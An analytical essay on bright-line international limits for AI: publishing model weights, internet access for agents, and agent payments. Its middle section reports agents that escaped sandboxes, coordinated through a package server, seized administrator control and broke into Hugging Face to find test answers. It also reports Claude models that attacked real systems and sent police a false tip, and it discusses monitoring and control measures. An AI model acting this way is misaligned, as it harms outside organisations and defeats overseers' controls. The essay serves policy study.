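The strongest reason to treat publishing a model's weights as a real dividing line is that it cannot be undone. Once the weights are public, the organisation that held them can no longer switch the model off for everyone, and neither can anyone else. There is no halfway state, because a freely available file cannot be recalled. This also makes breaching a limit on release unusually damaging to the side that wanted the limit, since retaliation can only discourage the next release.

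### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, to users of its apps and API, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. It published them on Hugging Face on that date. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei also announced support for running the model on its own chips.

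Moonshot had tried to make the release safer. Its engineers found that the model got better at breaking into software as training went on, although they had not deliberately trained it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of their response. The engineers traced the ability to security material in the general data used in a middle stage of training and in the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They removed the material from both and measured the effect.

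Each test task involved a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor, K3, had scored 33.3 per cent. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released version still had more than twice K3's score.

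If the line is drawn at release, Moonshot crossed it on 4 November, when it released the weights and gave up the power to refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and shut the service down. Someone worried mainly about misuse might choose 23 October instead, when strangers could first send requests to the model, though Moonshot still had those powers then. The twelve days in between could be useful under an agreement, because they give an objecting government time to act before the release becomes final.

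However, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and it had published K3's weights on 27 July, as Forkast reports. The rise from 33.3 to 90.5 per cent therefore came from further work on weights that anyone could already download. Few outsiders have the data and computing power to repeat it, but a rich laboratory or a government might. In that sense, Moonshot had already released part of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in July, when K3 looked fairly weak.

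American and British government testers evaluated K3 before its weights came out and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But TechInformed reports that K3 managed to run arbitrary code in none of 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. NIST, the US standards agency that published the American results, warned that its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability was less certain than for other models because it rested on this one set of tasks. Moonshot used a different test, so the scores can't be compared directly. Still, a regulator who cleared K3 for release because of its poor results would have allowed the release of weights that became the basis for a much stronger model three months later.

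If the line is drawn at release, Moonshot crossed it by publishing the weights, whether or not it had removed the hacking material. An agreement could exempt models cleaned in this way, but someone would then have to decide how much cleaning is enough, and the exemption would be a capability line. Moonshot's own standard is relative to other models. It does not want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The level permitted by such a standard rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. The comparison also leaves out the filters that closed services put between a model and its users.

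Moonshot's precaution was still worth taking, since it may hinder attackers with little skill or money. How much it helps depends on what it would cost an outsider to train the missing 9.5 points back in, and that cost is more useful to measure than the 81 per cent.

### Between private and public

Developers share models in many ways short of publication, and these might fill the gap with intermediate steps.

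| Form of sharing | Who has the weights | Can the developer end it? | Would a rival notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Developer | Yes | Yes, if the service is public |
| Customer fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Developer | Yes | Possibly |
| Weights on a client's servers | Developer and client | Only with the client's help or special hardware | Probably not |
| Sharing with an ally | Developer and ally | Only if the ally agrees | Probably not |
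| Theft | Developer and thief | No | Only if the thief or victim reveals it |
| Public release or leak | Anyone | No | Yes |
| Copy trained on the model's outputs | Copier, who has different weights | It can block accounts but cannot delete the copy | Perhaps, if the developer reports it |

Paid access and customer fine-tuning clearly do not cross the line. They are not necessarily safe, since fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from a closed model too, as MacCarthy points out. But if a customer does this on the developer's servers, the developer can delete the altered version.

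Once copies leave the developer's control, any outside holder could let the weights become public. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance per year of doing so, again assuming independence, the yearly risk is 2 per cent with one holder, 18 per cent with ten and 87 per cent with a hundred. The risk rises smoothly, with no jump between the thirtieth holder and the thirty-first, so a rule against sharing weights "too widely" would have the same weakness as the 150-kiloton threshold.

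Releasing weights only to selected researchers can quickly turn into open release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later an anonymous user posted the files on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating. CFG nevertheless recommends a stricter version for some advanced models, in which only credentialed researchers may download them, as with medical databases such as UK Biobank. One leak from an early scheme does not rule that out, but CFG's other suggestion, a sandbox in which researchers work with a model without receiving its weights, seems safer because it limits the number of copies.

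Drafters could therefore prohibit any copy of the weights outside the developer's control, which would keep the model recallable, but a rival government could rarely check compliance. Or they could prohibit only making the weights available for anyone to download. This would allow more private sharing but has the great advantage that any violation would be public. Between rivals, the ban on public downloads looks like the better choice. It should also cover leaks, since a government could otherwise arrange a release and call it an accident.

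The restraint condition, (p − q) × L ≥ g, shows how much this visibility helps deterrence. For a public release, a rival can download the file and run it, so p might be 0.99 and q 0.01. If crossing the line brings a gain of 10, a loss of 10.2 from the other side's response is enough to deter it. For a secret transfer to an ally, p might be 0.1 and q 0.05, and the loss would have to be 200. Theft is at least as hard to detect, because a competent thief leaves no trace and the victim may be too embarrassed to report it. A ban on public release also wouldn't cover the model that Amodei, in the statement for Anthropic, argued may be the most dangerous, one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

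Capability can also spread without a transfer of weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and got an assistant that resembled the original in simple tests. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a closed Anthropic model, on a large scale. Anthropic thinks distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's.

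Distillation offers no obvious place to draw a line, since a copier can always collect one more answer. A total ban would also affect ordinary practice. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's K2.5 to generate some early training data for its own model. Publishing weights can still serve as a bright line, because a distilled copy is a different and usually weaker model, and its owner crosses the line only by publishing it. But because of distillation, keeping the original weights private protects less of a developer's lead than it appears to.

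### The argument over restricting release

Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, so a bright line at weight release could now apply only to models above some level, which a scope clause would have to set. People disagree about where that level should be and what should happen above it.

CFG wants shared standards and tiers of access rather than a two-way choice between open and closed models. Most models would remain open, vetted researchers could download some of the more dangerous ones, and the most dangerous might stay closed to nearly everyone. Among the ten most downloaded text models in 2025, some were about 400 times the size of others, and Özcan and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat them alike. They also object that each developer decides for itself how open to be. Anthropic had flagged its closed Opus 4 model as potentially helpful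 to people building weapons of mass destruction, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open model that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks.

This could work well for a regulator with access to the models, but every boundary between tiers is a capability line, with the same difficulties Anthropic met in its own policy. CFG's case also starts from the fact that nobody can undo a release. CFG objects to a single rule for all models, which is compatible with treating publication as a distinct and final step.

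The article in AI Frontiers starts from the opposite presumption, that governments should permit powerful open models unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce by less burdensome means. Other people can often reduce the risk, for example by patching software or controlling the ingredients of weapons. Restrictions also leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose models outsiders cannot inspect or adapt. By the time of the article, developers had shared about 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The article does accept third-party tests before release if necessary.

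Part of this case is out of date. In August 2025 the article could still describe the advantage the best models gave attackers as negligible, but that is no longer true of hacking, because anyone can now download a model that solves four in five of Moonshot's exploit tasks. The concern about dependence on a few companies does not rest on that claim, and it becomes more serious as the models become more useful.

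Few proposals in 2026 would ban the publication of capable models outright. In July, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. More than 230 organisations eventually signed an open letter that Nvidia published. In a statement, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted such a ban. He thought it would mainly protect American AI companies from competition and would not stop criminals. He asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk, largely because anyone could download and modify it.

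Anthropic's draft bill, which it took to Congress in October, follows the same approach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill proposes letting the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give the government a similar power. Both drafts base the limit on an estimate of risk, so a similar rule between rival states would invite arguments over whether a model endangers 40 people or 60.

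Critics accuse Anthropic of serving its own interests. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investor David Sacks calls its strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the proposed exemption for less capable models a genuine answer to this criticism, provided that AI companies don't set the threshold alone. A flat ban on release would need little testing, so even a small company could comply cheaply, but a company built around open models would lose its main product.

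A more basic disagreement is over who gains from a release. The signatories of Nvidia's letter think defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and Mishcon de Reya adds that closed services regularly refuse even authorised security testing. Amodei thinks attackers may well gain more, especially in biology. Each view could be right in some fields, which would favour testing models over a flat rule if a trustworthy tester existed.

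Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web software project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that a government should block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A block by one country will often fail the second condition, because people can download a similar model from abroad. An agreement between the countries that produce the best models could change this, so the difficulty is partly a reason for countries to act together.

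### A rule that costs one side more

Such an agreement would burden the United States and China unequally, because the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, while Chinese companies dominate open release. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google signed the letter in defence of open weights, although both still depend on closed models. In October 2026 the top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed.

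Chinese developers have practical reasons for releasing their weights. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, which can leave them with too few to serve all their customers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines. Open release also wins users abroad, such as the American company Cursor, which used Kimi to help build its coding agent.

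A ban on release would therefore take away one of the main ways Chinese companies reach the world, and would relieve American companies of cheap competition. In the restraint condition, g is larger for China. If publishing is worth 40 to China and 10 to the United States, deterring China requires a response four times as large. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously more chips. Amodei wants to tighten chip controls but also acknowledges that safety testing would have to include China to be effective. These two aims conflict, because scarcer chips make Chinese companies more dependent on open release.

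The imbalance may not last. CFG noted in 2025 that the Chinese government might come to disapprove of its companies' openness. MacCarthy reports that Meta plans to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2 model, and Congress has been considering a bill to promote American open models over Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If American companies also came to rely on open release, a limit would burden the two countries more equally, but Washington would have less reason to accept it.

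The United States and Britain would also lose something if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, because they would know much less about what those companies can build. Foreign governments could still test any models on sale, but on the developers' terms. Britain's AI Security Institute has compared published Chinese models with closed ones on hacking tasks and found the Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Import AI (2026) reports that the institute intended to test K3 in the same way once the weights were out.

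## Internet access: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Connecting an agent to the internet is easier to undo than publishing a model, because the developer keeps the weights and can cut the connection later. But the connection lets the agent act on other people's computers, and most of what people fear from agents depends on it, including break-ins, unapproved spending and self-replication onto other machines.

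In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep those agents off the internet altogether, so the incident is a good test of what a rule of "no unsupervised internet access" would have to specify.

### From a blocked task to a break-in

According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the events leading to the incident began in the spring. The company ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet. Many agents could, however, use an internal server that supplied ordinary software packages. On 8 May, an agent that needed files it could not reach tried to escape its sandbox and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the package server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using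 the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had bypassed the network restrictions and reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents kept going until they overloaded the server late on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the server. It rebuilt the server, closed the gaps it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

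The agents were looking for answers to the ExploitGym test and guessed that Hugging Face might store them. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator control of part of them and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, did most of this.

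Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's report says the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates that contact to 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible when it made contact.

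On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, about agents in the company's own infrastructure. While following it up the next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

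### Access that nobody granted

An agreement that forbade developers to give agents unsupervised internet access would have restricted only a human decision. OpenAI would have complied with it in July, because it had decided to withhold access, but its agents gained access anyway and the harm the agreement was meant to prevent would still have occurred.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew about it. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break out of anything to reach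 the internet, but in both cases nobody had chosen to connect the agents.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking test, with the usual safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Such access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time, but the institute has since ended the practice. A rule about human decisions would cover this case but not the other two. Even then, AISI could have argued that its testers were supervising the model.

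Drafters could instead prohibit the outcome, so that an agent loose on the internet counts as crossing the line however it got there. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have broken that rule. But it would govern an AI system's behaviour, so a government could break it without meaning to.

Punishment can still do some good under an outcome rule, because it gives developers a reason to take care. Let r be the yearly chance that an agent gets out under ordinary precautions, s the smaller chance under stricter ones, and c the cost of the stricter ones. As before, the other side responds to a real crossing with probability p and to a false alarm with probability q, and its response costs L. Expected punishment is r × p × L + (1 − r) × q × L with ordinary precautions, and the same expression with s in place of r for stricter ones. The stricter ones pay for themselves when the difference is at least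 c:

(r − s) × (p − q) × L ≥ c

If stricter precautions cut the chance of an escape from 30 to 5 per cent, with p = 0.9, q = 0.05 and L = 50, they are worth taking as long as their burden is no more than 0.25 × 0.85 × 50 = 10.6. This limit depends on p − q, as the restraint condition does, so an outcome rule needs good detection just as much as a rule about decisions does.

It may be better to keep the line at a human act but choose a later one, by requiring a developer who learns that an agent has got online without permission to stop the run and report it. A team at OpenAI had that choice around 26 May, when it saw forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the intrusion. Staff may have had it again on 27 June, when they looked into an alert and let the run continue, but OpenAI's report doesn't establish that the staff on duty then knew of any outside connection. Such a rule cannot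 prevent a first escape, and it gives developers a reason to monitor less closely, so it would have to come with a duty to monitor.

### The victim knew first

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It could tell that the attackers were autonomous AI agents, but it did not publicly identify whose they were. The agents had worked partly through third parties' accounts and machines. The seismic signal from a nuclear explosion usually shows where it happened, and therefore which country to ask, but detecting an intruder in a company's servers doesn't reveal the source in the same way.

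Attribution took nine days from the first break-in on 11 July and depended on luck and cooperation. The alert on 19 July came from separate activity by a different model inside OpenAI's systems. Without it, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, might not have discovered for some time that its own agents were involved. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face for help, and the two companies compared evidence. A laboratory in a rival country would have had strong reasons not to contact Hugging Face, which might have blamed the wrong government in the meantime.

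Hugging Face may also have been unusually alert. Claude had broken into three organisations, with the earliest incident in April. Anthropic was at first able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. The Australian government waited longer than Hugging Face did. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is a close ally of the United States. If the two countries were rivals, a delay of about three months would look much like concealment, whatever the reason.

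For intrusions, then, p is the chance that the victim notices multiplied by the chance that it then finds out whose agent it was. If victims notice half of all break-ins and trace half of those, p is 0.25. In the example above, the stricter precautions would then be worth buying only if they cost no more than 0.25 × 0.20 × 50 = 2.5, less than a quarter of the earlier figure.

### Degrees of connection

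Even a developer that keeps full control of its agents has to decide how much of the internet to let them use, and there are many options between no access and full access.

| Connection | What the agent can reach | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Files inside its own environment | Anthropic believed it had this arrangement when Claude broke into real systems |
| Package mirror | An internal store of ordinary software | OpenAI's agents got from here to the open internet |
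| Filtered browsing | Web pages, through a service the developer controls | OpenAI's agents used it in May to write to Hugging Face's site |
| Approval for each action | Any site, if a person or a second model agrees | OpenAI found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |
| Free browsing | Any site | Mythos 5 exceeded its task in 9 of AISI's 43 runs |

The middle rows have no natural stopping place, since a developer can always allow one more site or make approval a little more automatic. Agents can also get around these restrictions, as some OpenAI agents did in May. They had permission to browse through a filter and used that access to set up their own relay to the wider internet, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion.

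A line between reading and writing would also leave gaps, though it looks more promising because loading a page seems harmless and submitting a form changes something in the world. Any request for a page also sends information out, and some data is off limits even to readers. In one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

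"No connection" is a focal point in Schelling's sense, as zero yield is for nuclear tests. Its definition would have to cover indirect connections, because OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet and reached it through a service they were allowed to use. Even after an intrusion of this size, OpenAI did not cut off all access. It has since barred its high-risk research tasks from direct or indirect access, except to a service that holds stored copies of web content for specific purposes. Other research tasks may fetch live pages, case by case.

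A ban on internet access would come too late for most agents. Businesses already give them browsers, online forms and advertising accounts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*), and an agent that books travel or looks up documentation is useless offline. To have any chance of acceptance, a rule would have to exempt these products.

One possible clause would cover only models running without their normal safeguards. The models were running this way in the break-ins at Hugging Face and the organisations in Anthropic's review, and in AISI's nine runs, because testers wanted to measure the most the models could do. Whether a developer has switched the safeguards off is a question of fact, so the clause would not need a score on a hacking test. It also has some experimental support. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models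 attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. However, OpenAI designed the test with hindsight and produced the result itself, and a tendency that falls a hundredfold can still cause trouble across millions of users. The clause would also do little about open-weight models, because their users can remove the safeguards themselves.

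### What "unsupervised" could mean

The word could mean that nobody records what the agent does, that no system watches it live, or that no person is involved, and each meaning would make a very different rule.

Logs are the weakest requirement, and the developers in these cases already had them. They are very useful after an incident, and Anthropic found its own incidents by reading old transcripts. But logs don't prevent break-ins, and someone has to read them. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these runs contained a fourth break-in, from January, which the company identified only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed more closely. A person working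 2,000 hours a year would have needed more than 75 years to review them at one minute each.

Requiring a person to approve each action has the same problem of volume. Dubach counts 17,613 recovered actions in the Hugging Face campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, or 108 hours. One person spending 30 seconds on each action would have needed 147 hours. Approval could work for a short list of serious actions, such as creating an account or submitting an official form, but the drafters would have to decide which actions belong on it.

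That leaves live monitoring with a person on call, which both companies have moved toward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents were quite open in their reasoning, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

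OpenAI's agents were arguably supervised in June by any of these definitions, since OpenAI had records, a monitoring tool raised an alert and a person looked at it. But nobody was required to stop the agents. OpenAI's new procedure partly addresses this, because staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A definition of "supervised" that an outsider could use would probably have to include a similar default, under which staff need a reason to let a run continue but not to stop it.

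Anthropic's incidents give little reason to think that an agent could supervise itself. The oldest of the three models, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published it. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the software registry removed it. When Anthropic later edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The newest model did stop once it concluded that its target was real, but Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

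### Anthropic's suspension, and how anyone would check it

On 9 October Anthropic published more cases, less serious than the break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency.

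Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that in July Claude used a police tip line form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam, so the direct harm was small, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had the tip in their files but had no way of knowing that an AI system had written it.

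Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. One company has thus voluntarily adopted something close to the act line under discussion. The measure is a useful precaution and shows that a developer can reverse the decision to connect its models, at least for a time. It is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic could confirm that the company is keeping to it.

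All the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Rijo points out that Anthropic made the product, investigated the incidents and wrote the report, and that the report omits both the number of incidents and the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic will also decide for itself when the monitoring is good enough. To outsiders, traffic from an evaluation with internet access looks like any other traffic from a company whose staff, products and customers constantly use the internet.

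An inspector would learn more from transcripts than from network settings, because transcripts record what the agents actually reached. The settings would not settle much, since OpenAI believed that its sandboxes were isolated and Anthropic believed that its tests were offline. After its July incidents, Anthropic discussed an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would get all the transcripts and be able to query the models. The plan helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic found the missed runs while assembling the transcripts to hand over. The episode also shows that an inspector needs to know that the set is complete. Comparing the transcripts with records of how the company used its computers might reveal missing runs, though a developer that wanted to cheat would presumably try to falsify both.

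The terms on which reviewers get access matter as much as their method. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to review the Hugging Face incident, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That window leaves out the first unintended access in May, the 27 June decision to let the run continue, and the days when OpenAI failed to connect its own agents with a break-in that was already public.

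A physical break from the internet would be the easiest thing to inspect. If a developer ran its riskiest tests on machines with no outside connection, an inspector could examine the cables and look for wireless equipment without reading any transcripts. Testing would be slower, because staff would have to carry software in by hand, and this approach could not cover agents whose job is to use the web. It would also let rival states keep secrets. Few governments would give a foreign inspector transcripts of hacking tests, because these would show what the model can do and which flaws it has found.

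An inspector would also have to check which activities fall outside the promise. Anthropic's suspension covers evaluations, but the company also uses Claude internally and has training environments in which Claude has internet access. It is now searching the transcripts from those environments for similar behaviour. A less scrupulous developer could get around a promise about evaluations by labelling an evaluation run as training.

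A duty to notify victims is easier to check than a suspension, because the victim knows when the notice arrived. Australia could tell, without access to OpenAI's network, that it had heard in September about something that happened in June. The duty would not help with breaches that nobody discovers, but it would let a government treat a late notice as a violation in itself, without proving that anyone meant the agent to get out.

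## Letting software spend money without approval

Financial regulators already prohibit one kind of unsupervised access. Stock exchanges accept orders only from member firms, usually brokers. By the late 2000s, some brokers let clients with automated trading programs use their connections to the exchange, and some of those orders went through without the broker checking them. Traders called this "naked" access. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, to end it.

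### A rule against missing checks

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a private trading venue, including those that let clients use their connection. It requires brokers to maintain controls that systematically limit the money they could lose. Their systems must check each order before sending it and reject any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit.

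The SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, gives rapid automated trading as the reason for the rule, yet the rule sets no speed limit. *A Return to Modesty* (2010), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the underlying concern that some brokers might not be controlling the risks properly. A speed limit would also have needed an arbitrary number. Speed matters less to a broker's survival than credit limits do, because even a slow client can keep losing money all day if no limit stops it. Whether an order passes through a check is a yes-or-no question, which an inspector can answer by examining the broker's systems.

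Software applies the limits far faster than anyone could read an order, so the check does not need a person. For trading programs, "supervised" therefore means that something outside the program can stop it. Developers have not settled on anything as definite for agents' internet access.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software defect left the order-routing system at the American broker Knight Capital unable to recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

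The trade site Advisor.ca reports that Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm had not linked it to order entry, so orders continued after Knight passed its own capital limits. No person could have approved 1,500 orders a second, but a preset limit linked to order entry could have stopped them. Knight traded 397 million shares, so at its average rate a cap of 10 million shares would have stopped trading after about 70 seconds.

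In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the loss, so the risk of such a loss probably gives firms a stronger reason to install good controls than the fine does.

The SEC charged Knight with having inadequate controls, not with allowing naked access. The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", so whether Knight's were adequate was a matter of judgement. The SEC could make that judgement because it had legal power over Knight and could investigate its systems and emails. A rival state would have no such power or access, so it could use only the clearer part of such a rule, the requirement that a check exist.

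### How an AI agent pays

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a public standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. It relies on "mandates", which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out a purchase with the person present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the seller signs it, which fixes the items and the price.
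2. The agent drafts one mandate for the goods and one for the payment. A separate approval screen, which must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows both to the person.
3. The person approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the approval system signs both mandates. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the seller's basket, so nobody can later substitute other goods.
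4. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandate and issues a token, a stand-in for the card number that works only for this purchase.
5. The seller and its payment processor check the mandates, charge the card and return signed receipts.

If the person will be absent, they approve limits in advance in "open" mandates. These mandates also contain the agent's public key, a code that lets others recognise its signature, so a different agent cannot use them. The agent later fills a basket and signs the final mandates itself. The card company and the seller then check the signatures and whether the basket is within the limits. If the seller is unsure that it is, it can return an error that brings the person back to decide.

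AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example of an open mandate with a $200 cap, one permitted seller and a one-hour expiry. The agent signs for a $199 purchase 13 seconds after the mandate is created.

Several companies hold parts of the record. The agent and the seller can produce the mandate for the goods, and the card company, card network and payment processor can produce the payment mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator would obtain them.

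### Person present: yes or no

Under AP2, a bank or card network can tell whether a person approved a particular purchase by checking whose key signed the final mandate, without needing to know anything about the agent's abilities. The original text of AP2 also required that a "Human Present v/s Not Present" signal always reach the network and the card issuer. The current *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says only that a transaction "may" carry signals that an agent took part. Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, third-party code for the older format, has a true-or-false field that, when false, lets the agent buy without further approval once the purchase meets the person's conditions.

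This makes unsupervised spending unusually easy for payment companies to see. A card network could count each day's purchases made without a person present, whereas nobody can count the models that have passed a given level of hacking skill.

AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign on the person's behalf, which makes the entry less reliable. In that case, the signature shows only that the provider vouched for the person's approval, so a careless or dishonest provider could record a person as present when nobody had looked at the basket.

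### Caps, standing instructions and approved sellers

AP2 lets a person limit the amount of each purchase, the total budget, the permitted sellers, the dates and how often the agent may buy. Someone who allows on-demand purchases of up to $20 each within a $1,000 budget has authorised 50 purchases at the $20 limit with one signature. As with partial internet access, these limits create intermediate steps between approving each payment and letting the agent spend freely.

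Companies expect to move along these steps. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected people to approve most agents' purchases at first. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes the later arrangement, in which users set spending caps, restrict sellers and choose when the agent must ask. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that requiring approval for every purchase will not and should not last, because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. Wagman also wants mandates to record the user's priorities, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That would probably make delegation safer, but it would add more intermediate steps.

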